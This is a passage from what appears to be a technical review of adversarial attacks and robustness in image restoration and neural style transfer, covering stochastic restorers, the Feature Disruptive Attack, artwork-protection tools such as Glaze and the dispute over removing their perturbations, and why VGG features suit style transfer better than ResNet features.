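A stochastic restorer avoids the theorem because it can return different outputs for the same input. In the coin-flip example, it could ignore the input and toss a fair coin. Its joint perceptual index would be zero, and perturbing the input would not change the probability of either answer. Ohayon et al. (2022) proved that when the degradation is deterministic, the only restorer with perfect realism and consistency is a posterior sampler, which draws from the possible originals with the correct probabilities.

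For a stochastic restorer $G(y,Z)$ with random noise $Z$, they measure sensitivity by using the same noise for the clean and perturbed inputs and averaging over many draws:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\|G(y,Z)-G(y+\delta,Z)\|_2^2\right].$$

This prevents ordinary variation between draws from counting as damage. They tested the idea by training four versions of one network to fill in the hidden upper three quarters of 64 by 64 pixel face images. Two versions received random noise and two did not, and one of each kind was also trained with a penalty on the sensitivity above. The last column gives the PSNR between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs, using the same noise for both.

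| Version | FID (lower is better) | Recall | Variation for one input | Output PSNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 14.37 | 0.382 | 0 | 3.5 dB |
| Deterministic, with penalty | 39.09 | 0.022 | 0 | 23.7 dB |
| Stochastic | 14.10 | 0.388 | 0.007 | 6.9 dB |
| Stochastic, with penalty | 19.27 | 0.268 | 0.105 | 26.2 dB |

The penalty made both kinds of network far more stable. The deterministic network lost nearly all of its variety, with recall falling from 0.382 to 0.022. The stochastic network kept most of its realism, but its recall fell by almost a third. In super-resolution at 4×, 8× and 16×, the stabilised deterministic network always had the worst FID, and its disadvantage grew with the enlargement factor. At larger factors, the input image contains less information and matches more possible originals, so a stable deterministic network misses more of them.

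Adding random noise was not enough without the penalty, which pushed the stochastic network to use the noise. Without the penalty, the network made almost no use of the noise, returned nearly the same face every time and was almost as fragile as the deterministic one.

Ohayon and colleagues also attacked SRFlow, an existing stochastic super-resolution network, with Choi and colleagues' method, averaging the attack's loss over ten noise draws. SRFlow was about as robust as EDSR and much more robust than ESRGAN, which produces images of similar perceptual quality to SRFlow's. Realistic restorers are therefore not always fragile. The result doesn't prove that randomness made SRFlow more robust, because SRFlow and ESRGAN are different kinds of network, as Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge.

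Deterministic restorers have practical advantages. A radiologist may want software that produces the same image each time it processes a scan, not several versions to reconcile. A posterior sampler can also be unstable if a small change in the input sharply changes the true probabilities. Ohayon and colleagues assume that this does not happen for natural images.

Later evidence on diffusion models, which also sample at random, is mixed. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) describes standard diffusion sampling as stable, but proposes modifying it to make it robust to outliers. Its theory mainly covers linear problems, and its experiments mostly use noise that is equally strong in all directions, unlike an adversarial perturbation.

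*On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) reports that perturbations of size 0.01, computed on a different network called ResUnet++, distorted the grey matter in a diffusion model's reconstruction of the brain. The attack did not need access to the diffusion model's weights, and its success shows that random sampling does not guarantee robustness. A trained diffusion model only approximates the posterior, and its approximation can be unstable even where the true posterior changes gently.

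## Disrupting style transfer through the content or style image

In style transfer, an attacker can perturb either the photograph or the artwork. Researchers have perturbed photographs mainly to test how fragile the networks are, and they perturb artworks to stop other people from copying an artist's style.

### An early example

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2017) gave an early example of disruption through the content image in their review *Neural Style Transfer*, in a revision that covers work up to March 2018. They perturbed a photograph and restyled it with a transformation network of the kind that Johnson and colleagues train. The scene was still recognisable in the perturbed photograph, but barely in the restyled picture. The same network restyled the clean photograph normally.

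Jing and colleagues did not know why some perturbations have this effect, or whether ordinary users' photographs with similar noise would still come out in the desired style. They show one picture, without a score or a comparison with random noise of the same strength. It shows that such images exist, but not how common they are or how small the perturbation can be.

### Why a wrong label leaves the content intact

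*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) starts from the observation that ordinary attacks make a classifier name the wrong object, often with high confidence, yet the method of Gatys and colleagues still restyles the attacked photographs normally.

To find out why, they used feature inversion, which searches for a new image that produces the same responses at one layer of a network as the original image. The new image shows what information the layer still holds. For photographs altered to make the classifier mislabel them, the inversions from VGG-16 and Inception-V3 looked remarkably like those of the clean photographs, so the inner layers still represented the correct scene even though the classifier's answer was wrong.

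This is unsurprising because these attacks follow the gradient of a loss that depends only on the class scores at the end of the network. A class score is a weighted sum of the responses in the last hidden layer, so small changes in those responses can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. Style transfer never uses the class scores. Gatys and colleagues compute the content loss from a middle layer, so the optimisation still produces a house if the responses in that layer represent one.

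Ganeshan and colleagues also measured how wrong the new labels were. Using the classifier's confidence ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they recorded the new label's rank before the attack and the old label's rank after it, then averaged each over the images whose label changed. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 with five steps and a budget of 4/255. PGD-CW raises the best competing class above the predicted one, PGD-ML lowers confidence in the predicted class, and PGD-LL pushes the image towards the class that originally had the lowest confidence. FDA (Feature Disruptive Attack) is their own method.

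| Attack | Images with a changed label | Earlier rank of the new label | Later rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CW | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD-ML | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD-LL | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

PGD-CW changes nearly every label, but on average the network had already ranked the new class fifth. The network might, for example, mistake one breed of dog for another. PGD-LL changes the label to a very different class but leaves the true class ranked fairly high. FDA changes slightly fewer labels than the other two attacks, but the new class originally ranked hundreds of places down, and the true class falls by hundreds of places.

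### The Feature Disruptive Attack

FDA attacks a network's hidden layers and does not use its class scores. It first runs the clean image through the network. At each position in a layer, it then splits the channels into those that respond above the mean across channels and those that respond below it. Ganeshan and colleagues treat the above-mean responses as support for what the network currently recognises. They concede that this is not true of every such response, but found the approximation usable.

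The attack then weakens the strong responses and strengthens the weak ones. Let $S_l$ be the set of responses in layer $l$ that were above the mean for the clean image $x$, and $\bar S_l$ the set of those below it. The attacker looks for an image $\tilde x$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_l\left(\log\|\phi_l(\tilde x)_{\bar S_l}\|_2-\log\|\phi_l(\tilde x)_{S_l}\|_2\right),$$

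where the sum runs over every nonlinear step in the network. Suppose that four channels respond with (4, 3, 1, 0) at some position. Their mean is 2, so the first two channels are strong, with a length of 5, and the last two are weak, with a length of 1. The contribution is log(1/5), or about −1.6. If the attack changes the responses to (1.5, 2, 3, 4), the lengths become 2.5 and 5, and the contribution rises to log 2, about 0.7. The channels keep their original grouping throughout. (The real attack computes the two lengths over a whole layer, not position by position.)

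A plain feature distance increases under some changes that do little harm. Doubling the four responses from (4, 3, 1, 0) to (8, 6, 2, 0) gives a squared distance of 26, although the pattern is the same. Doubling does not change the FDA objective, which depends on the ratio of weak to strong responses. For the same reason, a layer with large responses does not dominate the sum. The gradient is also generally nonzero at the clean image, so the search does not need a random start.

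Ganeshan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, then measured the cosine distance between the last hidden layer's responses before and after the attack. This distance is 0 when the two sets of responses have the same pattern and 1 when the patterns are unrelated. On ResNet-152, FDA reached 0.81, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for the three label attacks. The gap was much smaller on Inception-V3, where FDA reached 0.55 and the label attacks 0.41 to 0.51. On a third classifier, PNASNet, FDA also changed the intermediate layers much more than the label attacks did.

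### A test on image captions

The numerical evidence that this damage matters outside classification comes from captioning. To build Show-and-Tell, a program that describes photographs in a sentence, its developers added a language component to an Inception-V3 classifier and trained the whole for another two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their perturbations on the original classifier, then gave the perturbed images to the captioning program. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the starting point but not the finished network. Others have tried similar attacks on VGG features against object detection and segmentation.

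The table gives CIDEr, which scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human-written captions, and SPICE, which focuses on the objects and relations the caption mentions. All attacks used ten steps and a budget of 8/255. MI-FGSM is another label attack. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attacker had the captioning model's weights.

| Input | CIDEr, grey-box | SPICE, grey-box | CIDEr, full access |
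|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 103.21 | 18.07 | 94.90 |
| PGD-ML | 47.95 | 9.60 | 31.70 |
| PGD-LL | 47.13 | 9.45 | not tested |
| MI-FGSM | 49.23 | 10.02 | 31.21 |
| Attack designed for captioning | not tested | not tested | 10.80 |
| FDA | 4.90 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| White noise instead of a photograph | 2.84 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

After FDA, the captions matched the photographs hardly better than captions written for white noise. The label attacks cut the score by about half. All the attacks had the same perturbation budget, so perturbation size cannot explain the difference. A test with random noise added to the photographs would have helped show how much of the label attacks' effect is real transfer.

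FDA did only slightly better with access to the finished program than without it (4.14 against 4.90). The weakness inherited from the classifier remained after two million steps of further training.

On Inception-V3, FDA changed the last hidden layer only a little more than the label attacks did, yet it left CIDEr about ten times lower than they did. Cosine distance at a single layer is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The direction of the change may matter more than its size, since a label attack can shift the responses towards a similar object, and much of the caption would still fit that object.

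### What the restyled pictures show

Ganeshan and colleagues illustrate the effect on style transfer with images but report no quantitative scores. In their example using the method of Gatys and colleagues, a photograph attacked with PGD keeps its structure after restyling, while one attacked with FDA loses it. This is consistent with how FDA works, since it corrupts the network responses that the method uses as its content target.

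They also disrupted a feed-forward network from Johnson and colleagues and reported similar effects on restyled video. For this they needed the transformation network's weights and ran FDA on its own layers, so these pictures do not show that a perturbation computed on VGG also disrupts a network trained with VGG.

Ganeshan and colleagues write that PGD-like attacks are infeasible against a style transfer network because it has no class scores to attack. This rules out attacks on the label, but Choi and colleagues attacked super-resolution networks with PGD without using class scores. Comparing FDA with such an attack would show whether disrupting every layer is worth the effort.

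### Perturbing the artwork instead

An artist who wants to prevent copying controls only the artwork. Someone else chooses the content image, so the perturbation has to work with any content image. *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem.

Ideally, they would maximise the damage to the restyled picture averaged over all possible photographs. They estimated that a fair sample would need at least 10,000 photographs for every artwork, too many for a slow method such as that of Gatys and colleagues. So they left the photographs out and attacked a summary of the artwork's style. For an artwork $x$ and its protected version $x^*$, they maximise

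$$J(x,x^*)=\sum_l\left(\|\mu_l(x)-\mu_l(x^*)\|_2^2+\|\sigma_l(x)-\sigma_l(x^*)\|_2^2\right),$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ hold the mean and standard deviation of every channel at layer $l$ of VGG-19. They use four layers. In earlier experiments that they cite, matching only the means carried over an artwork's colours, and matching only the standard deviations carried over its texture.

The same numbers enter the Gram matrix. For a filter $i$ with $M$ positions, the diagonal entry is

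$$G_{ii}=\sum_k F_{ik}^2=M(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2),$$

so an attack that shifts the means and standard deviations will usually shift the style target of Gatys and colleagues as well.

To hide the perturbation, Guo and colleagues confine it to finely detailed parts of the picture, where people notice changes less. They find these parts by blurring the artwork and comparing it with the original. As printed, their rule selects every pixel that is brighter than its blurred surroundings. This is only a rough test for detail, because it can select pixels in an almost smooth sky and leaves out the dark side of an edge. The search runs for 100 PGD steps and resets all unselected pixels to their original values after each step.

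They tested the protected artworks on five style-transfer methods: that of Gatys and colleagues; AdaIN, which gives the photograph's features the artwork's means and standard deviations; EFDM, which matches the whole distribution of the features; OST, which computes the match with a formula; and SANet, which uses attention. They used about 300 pairs of photographs and paintings, and tried a universal perturbation for comparison.

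They scored the change in each picture with a colour version of SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and with a colour distance of their own. The colour distance takes how often each colour value occurs in the two images and measures how far the values would have to move to make the two distributions equal. Low SSIM and high colour distance are bad for the artwork in the first row of the table, but the artist wants them in the other rows.

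| Picture compared with its unprotected version | SSIM, locally adaptive attack | SSIM, universal pattern | Colour distance, locally adaptive attack | Colour distance, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The artwork itself | 0.613 | 0.356 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Output of Gatys and colleagues' method | 0.239 | 0.306 | 0.132 | 0.148 |
| Output of AdaIN | 0.389 | 0.456 | 0.191 | 0.141 |
| Output of OST | 0.367 | 0.312 | 0.071 | 0.121 |
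| Output of SANet | 0.315 | 0.260 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Output of EFDM | 0.367 | 0.422 | 0.180 | 0.132 |

All five outputs changed a good deal. For comparison, Guo and colleagues measured the colour distance between ordinary EFDM outputs, which averaged 0.046 for two pictures with the same style but different content, and 0.298 for two with the same content but different styles. Protecting the artwork shifted EFDM's output by 0.180, more than half the average difference between styles.

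On average, the universal pattern damaged the outputs about as much as the locally adaptive attack did, and on OST and SANet it did more damage. The advantage of the locally adaptive attack is that it spoils the artwork less.

The choice of methods also favours the attack. AdaIN and EFDM use the same version of VGG-19 as the attack and still need it to restyle a picture after training, so an artist can use public weights to attack part of the working system directly. The networks of Johnson and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues did not test, differ because they process the artwork only during training. None of the five methods tested resembles the diffusion models that people now use to imitate artists.

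### The visible cost

The locally adaptive attack lets a pixel change by up to 80 of the 255 brightness levels, ten times the usual limit in attacks on classifiers. Guo and colleagues call the result imperceptible in some places and acceptable in others. The SSIM between the artwork and its protected version was 0.613, which makes "acceptable" the safer description, though no artists or viewers took part in the evaluation to confirm it. Lower limits kept the artwork closer to the original but did less damage to the outputs.

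The LPIPS distance between the original and the protected artwork also seems large, at 0.404, but it probably exaggerates the change a person would see, because the attack was designed to shift VGG features and this version of LPIPS compares VGG features. SSIM doesn't use VGG features, so it doesn't have this problem.

Ordinary image processing also removes some of the protection. JPEG compression at 75 per cent quality had little effect, reducing the average colour distance in the outputs from 0.141 to about 0.134. (The printed average of 0.120 does not match the individual results.) Blurring reduced it to 0.075 and raised the average SSIM from 0.336 to 0.521. Guo and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, but an artist might not, since blurring roughly halves the colour effect. They also found the attack more effective on abstract paintings than on realistic ones, possibly because bold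 colours and fine detail leave more room for changes.

### Glaze and imitation by diffusion models

To imitate an artist today, people usually fine-tune a text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion on a small collection of the artist's pictures, as few as 20. The model can then draw new subjects in that style. Protection has to survive this training, not just a single pass through a network.

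*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) presents a tool for protecting artworks from diffusion models trained to copy an artist's style. These models use an encoder to compress pictures into features. Glaze perturbs an artwork so that its features resemble those of the same picture in another style, and a model that trains on several such artworks learns the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues first tried tools that protect photographs from face recognition, but they did not work. Those tools push an image's features away from the original in any direction. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but an image generator's encoder must also retain the objects, their layout and the colours, so an undirected perturbation mostly changes features unrelated to style.

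Glaze solves this with style transfer. It picks a target style $T$ that is fairly far from the artist's own, such as that of a particular historical painter, and uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the artwork $x$ in that style. The repainted version $\Omega(x,T)$ has the same subject and layout, so its features differ from the original's mainly in style. With $\Phi$ for the encoder, Glaze then searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

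$$\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2+\alpha\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\ 0\right).$$

The second term penalises visible change once the LPIPS distance exceeds a limit $p$, which was 0.05 in the main tests.

A small LPIPS distance does not guarantee that a change is hard to see, but Shan and colleagues also surveyed 1,156 members of the art community, nearly all of them artists. Shown pairs of original and protected pictures, more than 92 per cent were willing to post the protected versions on their own websites. At a limit of 0.2, where the change is plainly visible, about a third were still willing to. Some said they already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution.

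Participants also compared imitations with the artists' real work and rated whether Glaze had prevented the copying. For models trained on unprotected art, they judged the protection successful in 4.6 per cent of ratings, which roughly indicates how often imitation fails without Glaze. With Glaze, the figure was 93.3 per cent. It was still 87.2 per cent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, and above 85 per cent against the countermeasures that Shan and colleagues tried. An ugly imitation counts as a success for Glaze in these ratings even if the style is recognisable, which is reasonable for artists who worry about losing customers.

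### The dispute over Glaze

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported a much less favourable result in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. People should prefer the image that came from protected art half of the time if protection fails completely, and almost never if it works.

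Even when no one tried to remove the protection, people preferred the image generated by a model fine-tuned on Glaze-protected art in 30 per cent of comparisons. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation of Glaze implies a rate of at most 10 per cent. They attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software and settings, which an artist can't control.

The most effective single countermeasure built from existing tools raised the figure for the median artist above 40 per cent for each of the three protections. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 per cent) and contemporary ones (43.5 per cent), so it does not depend on the model having already been trained on the artist's work. When Hönig and colleagues chose the best of four countermeasures for each image, the results matched or beat imitations of unprotected art. This comparison slightly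 favours the countermeasures, because there was only one attempt at imitating the unprotected art.

The evaluators were paid online workers, not artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most were reluctant to help expose the limits of tools that protect them. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because lay people buy art. The sample of ten artists was also small, and the protection varied a lot between them. Imitation of protected art tended to fail for artists whom the model imitated badly even without protection.

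They argue more broadly that the forger benefits from acting second. An artist has to publish a perturbation that will work against every training method, including ones that don't exist yet, while a forger can download the picture, wait, and choose the method afterwards. The perturbation therefore has to transfer to unknown methods, which is harder than transferring between super-resolution networks, where transfer was already unreliable. Updating the tool helps only new pictures, and copies of the old ones may remain in archives.

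The developers of Glaze replied in a note on the project's website. They confirmed in their own tests that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 with changes aimed at it. They objected that removing the protection often degrades the picture too, particularly faces, textured art and high-contrast work, so a model trained on the result loses some of the style. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the developers added that the code produced better images than their own reconstruction of the attack. They found that the attack had the strongest effects on art with clear colours and little texture, and on styles that the models already know well, such as anime.

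Neither side claims that Glaze's protection is permanent. Shan and colleagues wrote in the original paper that a future countermeasure might defeat it and expose previously protected art. The two sides disagree about whether artists should use such a tool anyway. Glaze's developers compare it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues answer that a false sense of security can lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

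Who is right depends on what an artist would do without the tool. An artist who has to post pictures to find customers loses little except some image quality by protecting them. One who would otherwise withhold new work is worse off if the protection fails. Both groups are large. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 95 per cent of artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of these had reduced or removed it because of AI imitation, or expected to. The comparison with virus scanners is weaker for the second group, because a scanner's update protects files already on the computer, while an update to Glaze cannot protect a picture that a forger has already saved.

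Glaze's website now also carries a warning that the tool's changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and that it gives little or no protection to styles already part of the base models.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*LightShed* adds to these doubts. It reports that its method recognises pictures protected by several tools, including Glaze and NightShade, and removes the perturbation. The method detected 99.98 per cent of pictures treated with NightShade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones, but this detection rate does not apply to Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), people had by then downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times.

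*StyleProtect* (2025) claims the highest style protection and the second-shortest running time among the methods it compares. It scores protection with two automatic measures of style similarity, whereas Shan and colleagues and Hönig and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement because they did not trust automatic scores to recognise a successful imitation. It also uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 both to compute the perturbation and to imitate the artist, so its results provide little evidence that the protection transfers to other models.

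Hönig and colleagues also criticised existing tools for giving artists no way to check how well their pictures are protected. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how well a given artwork will be protected and to adjust the protection accordingly.

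## Why style transfer works with VGG features and fails with ordinary ResNets

Style transfer can also fail without an adversarial attack. The method of Gatys and colleagues produces good pictures with VGG as the loss network but poor ones with most other classifiers, even those that classify objects more accurately. The usual example is ResNet-50, a classifier with residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. When ResNet-50 replaces VGG, the picture takes on some of the artwork's colours but few of its brush strokes, and it looks noisy.

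One explanation is that the failure comes from non-robust features, which are brittle patterns that help a classifier but mean nothing to people. If so, the weakness that lets an attacker fool a perceptual loss also degrades images when there is no attack. A rival explanation is that the failure comes from the residual connections and is unrelated to adversarial robustness.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) lists some earlier guesses about why style transfer works better with VGG. VGG is a very large network, so it may keep information that other classifiers discard, an idea also raised in a Reddit discussion started by the writer gwern. Other classifiers also shrink their feature maps more aggressively and may lose spatial detail. Mordvintsev and colleagues themselves suspected checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which arise when a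 filter moves in steps that do not divide its width. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The gradient is then stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular grid.

### Nakano's hypothesis and test

Nakano started from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on deliberately mislabelled images. The useful information in these images lay in perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. VGG performed much worse than the other architectures, which Nakano took to mean that it is worse at capturing non-robust features. If so, style transfer with VGG would have to lower the loss mainly through visible patterns, whereas with ResNet-50 it could do so through patterns invisible to people.

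The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the perturbations carried the non-robust features of a ResNet-50, and VGG may rely on other non-robust features that a ResNet-50 does not share. The attacks on LPIPS also show that VGG's features, taken together, are easy to manipulate.

Nakano tested the idea by running the same style-transfer program with three loss networks: an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and an ordinary VGG-19. For both ResNets, the style features came from the end of each of the four groups of residual blocks, and the content features came from the third group. For VGG-19, Nakano used the usual five style layers and one content layer. The best settings differ between networks, so Nakano ran a small grid search for each image and picked each network's best output by hand.

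The adversarially trained ResNet produced far better pictures than the ordinary one. The two networks differ only in their weights, so this is good evidence that adversarial training helps. Nakano gives no scores and picked the best outputs by hand, which leaves room for bias, but did the same for the ordinary ResNet. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features but may also change other properties that matter for style transfer.

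The robust ResNet's pictures were noisier than VGG's and contained artefacts, although they looked as good at first glance. The artefacts became severe when the search started from random noise instead of the photograph. Nakano suggests checkerboard patterns and the ResNet's max pooling as possible causes. The VGG-19 in the test used average pooling, so the two networks were not compared under quite the same conditions.

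### The AlexNet objection

Nakano also raised an objection to the hypothesis. If robustness explains VGG's success, VGG should be unusually robust. But in published measurements, VGG is only slightly more robust than ResNet and less robust than AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier that was thought to be bad at style transfer. Nakano therefore allowed that adversarial training might only mask the true cause of ResNet's failure, which would make it sufficient but not necessary for good style transfer.

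In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if the loss uses its first four convolutional layers. The resulting images had checkerboard patterns much like those from the robust ResNet. Both networks still transferred style, so the patterns are probably not why ordinary ResNets fail.

When Ilyas and colleagues computed the content and style losses with different networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 worked well for the content loss, but the choice of network for the style loss made a large difference. The starting point of the search may partly explain why ResNet-50 was good enough for content. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, note that the search usually begins with the photograph itself, which can make the content loss negligible. A weak content network can then do little harm.

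### Measuring the robustness of a layer

The style loss ignores a classifier's final answer, which is why Ilyas and colleagues proposed their ratio for single layers:

$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\|f(x)-f(z)\|_2\big]}.$$

Here $x$ and $z$ are random images, and $\delta$ is a small perturbation. Suppose the outputs for two random images are 50 units apart on average. If the worst small perturbation moves the output by 5 units, $R(f)$ is 0.1, and if it moves it by 40 units, $R(f)$ is 0.8. A lower value means a more robust layer. Dividing by the average distance makes layers with different scales comparable, because doubling every response doubles both distances and leaves the ratio unchanged.

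By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. This answers the AlexNet objection, since a classifier can have robust early layers and still make fragile predictions. It is also compatible with the successful attacks on LPIPS, because LPIPS also uses VGG's later layers and rescales weak responses, which can magnify a small change.

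Ilyas and colleagues then computed the style loss from one layer at a time and kept an ordinary ResNet-50 for the content loss. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet transferred style, but their later, less robust layers failed. Every layer of the adversarially trained ResNet, including the last, was robust and transferred style.

Comparing layers within one network holds architecture and training fixed, but not depth. Later layers represent larger structures and less fine detail, which could make them worse for style regardless of their robustness. However, the last layer of the robust ResNet worked despite being deeper than any layer of VGG-16, so depth alone cannot explain the failures. The evidence, a small set of pictures judged by eye, shows that robust layers tend to work but does not isolate robustness as the cause.

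### Residual connections and peaked responses

Wang and colleagues varied the filter size, depth, number of channels, normalisation and pooling of their networks, and concluded that residual connections account for most of the ResNet's poor performance. Removing these connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights greatly improved its pictures. Smaller filters in the first layer, simpler blocks and max pooling between stages brought the results still closer to VGG's. Putting residual connections back into this VGG-like network undid the gains and produced the worst pictures in the comparison.

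A residual block adds its input $F^{l-1}$ to a computed correction $B(F^{l-1})$:

$$F^l=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(B(F^{l-1})+F^{l-1}\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the input from the previous block is never negative. A large response therefore stays large unless the correction the block adds there is large and negative. Wang and colleagues argue that a network may be unable to produce such a correction without creating large values in other channels, which then pass to the next block. When they tracked individual responses through the layers, the largest ones grew with depth while many others stayed small.

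They measured this unevenness with a normalised entropy. For the $N$ responses $F_i$ in a layer,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{F_i}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

The first formula, a softmax, turns the responses into positive numbers that add up to 1. The entropy $H$ is 1 if all the responses are equal and close to 0 if one dominates. On ten style images, the entropy fell with depth in randomly initialized networks with residual connections and stayed high in those without them.

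Peaks harm style transfer because the style loss squares its errors. If a Gram matrix has one entry of 100 and many entries of 1, a 10 per cent error in the large entry adds 100 to the squared error, as much as setting a hundred of the small entries to zero. The optimisation therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and matches the rest poorly.

In one variant of the ResNet, Wang and colleagues moved the shortcut so that it no longer carried only non-negative values, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76 to 62 per cent. They therefore changed the loss rather than the network.

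### Smoothing the responses

Wang and colleagues' method, SWAG (Stylization With Activation smoothinG), applies a softmax to each layer's activations before computing the content and style losses. It leaves the network and its weights unchanged, so it needs no adversarial training.

To evaluate smoothing, they showed people pairs of restyled pictures and asked which one looked more like the artwork. Thirty people judged each comparison. The table shows how often they preferred the picture made with smoothing. Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer. In the last two columns, the VGG-19 has the same kind of weights, pretrained or random, as the smoothed network.

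| Smoothed network | Against itself without smoothing, pretrained | Against itself without smoothing, random | Against ordinary VGG-19, pretrained | Against ordinary VGG-19, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% |

VGG showed no measurable gain, given margins of error of about 3 to 6 percentage points. That fits the explanation, because VGG's responses were already fairly even. The other three networks all improved enough to beat ordinary VGG. Smoothing also improved the pictures from two other style-transfer methods, including the feed-forward method of Johnson and colleagues.

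The question participants were asked favours pictures with a strong style, so a method that kept less of the photograph could win without being better overall. In a separate test that partly addresses this concern, Wang and colleagues rebuilt photographs from a ResNet's features, starting from random noise. Smoothing raised the average PSNR from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels, so the content features remained at least as usable as before.

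Inception-v3 fits this explanation less well. Wang and colleagues group it with the networks that have shortcuts, but they also describe its blocks as parallel paths whose features merge, which differs from a ResNet's addition. Smoothing still improved its pictures, so residual addition may not be the only thing that makes a network unsuitable.

### Networks with random weights

Much of the architectural evidence comes from networks with random weights, where VGG also beats ResNet. These networks are untrained, so they cannot have learned non-robust features. Nakano's hypothesis in its original form therefore cannot explain the gap between them.

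Wang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for style transfer than learned weights do. This holds for their random networks but does not explain Nakano's result, where changing only the weights made the difference. The layer-robustness account is also still partly viable, because $R(f)$ applies to any network, trained or not. A random ResNet whose responses grow from block to block might well be more sensitive to small changes than a random VGG. Measuring $R(f)$ on both would show whether it is.

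Earlier work on random networks suggests another possible cause, the scale of the losses. Gatys and colleagues had obtained only white noise when they tried to synthesise textures with a randomly weighted VGG, which seemed to show that the trained filters were essential. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, suspected that the layers' losses were badly weighted. They set the weight of each layer's loss so that all layers had a similar effect on the image's pixels. A random VGG then produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and it restyled photographs too.

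For each layer, He et al. drew several sets of random weights and kept the one that best reconstructed a reference picture of a monkey. Wang et al. considered this an unfair advantage and used random weights without selection. VGG still worked with these weights.

*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) points to a similar numerical problem. It multiplies the loss and its gradients by ten million to keep the optimiser from stopping too early, and suggests that early stopping may have caused the negative results for random networks. A failed image is therefore weak evidence against a network's features until someone has checked the weights and the optimiser.

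### Peaks or scale

The same caution applies to smoothing, because the softmax changes the scale of the responses as well as their pattern. It flattens small responses but can sharpen large ones. For example, it turns (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) into about (0.32, 0.24, 0.22, 0.22), but it turns (4, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02), which raises the largest response's share of the total from 80 to 92 per cent.

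Wang and colleagues report that smoothing raises the entropy, but the increase follows largely from the formula. Smoothed responses all lie between 0 and 1, and a layer can contain 200,000 of them. The entropy formula applies the softmax again, and with so many values in that narrow range, the result is close to 1 almost regardless of their pattern.

A simpler repair makes it doubtful that peaks are the main problem. Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the responses by a small constant also works. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a ResNet with a constant of 0.001, along with softmax and two functions that compress large values, the hyperbolic tangent and softsign. All four gave similar pictures, better than those from the unsmoothed ResNet. The comparison covers four images and has no scores.

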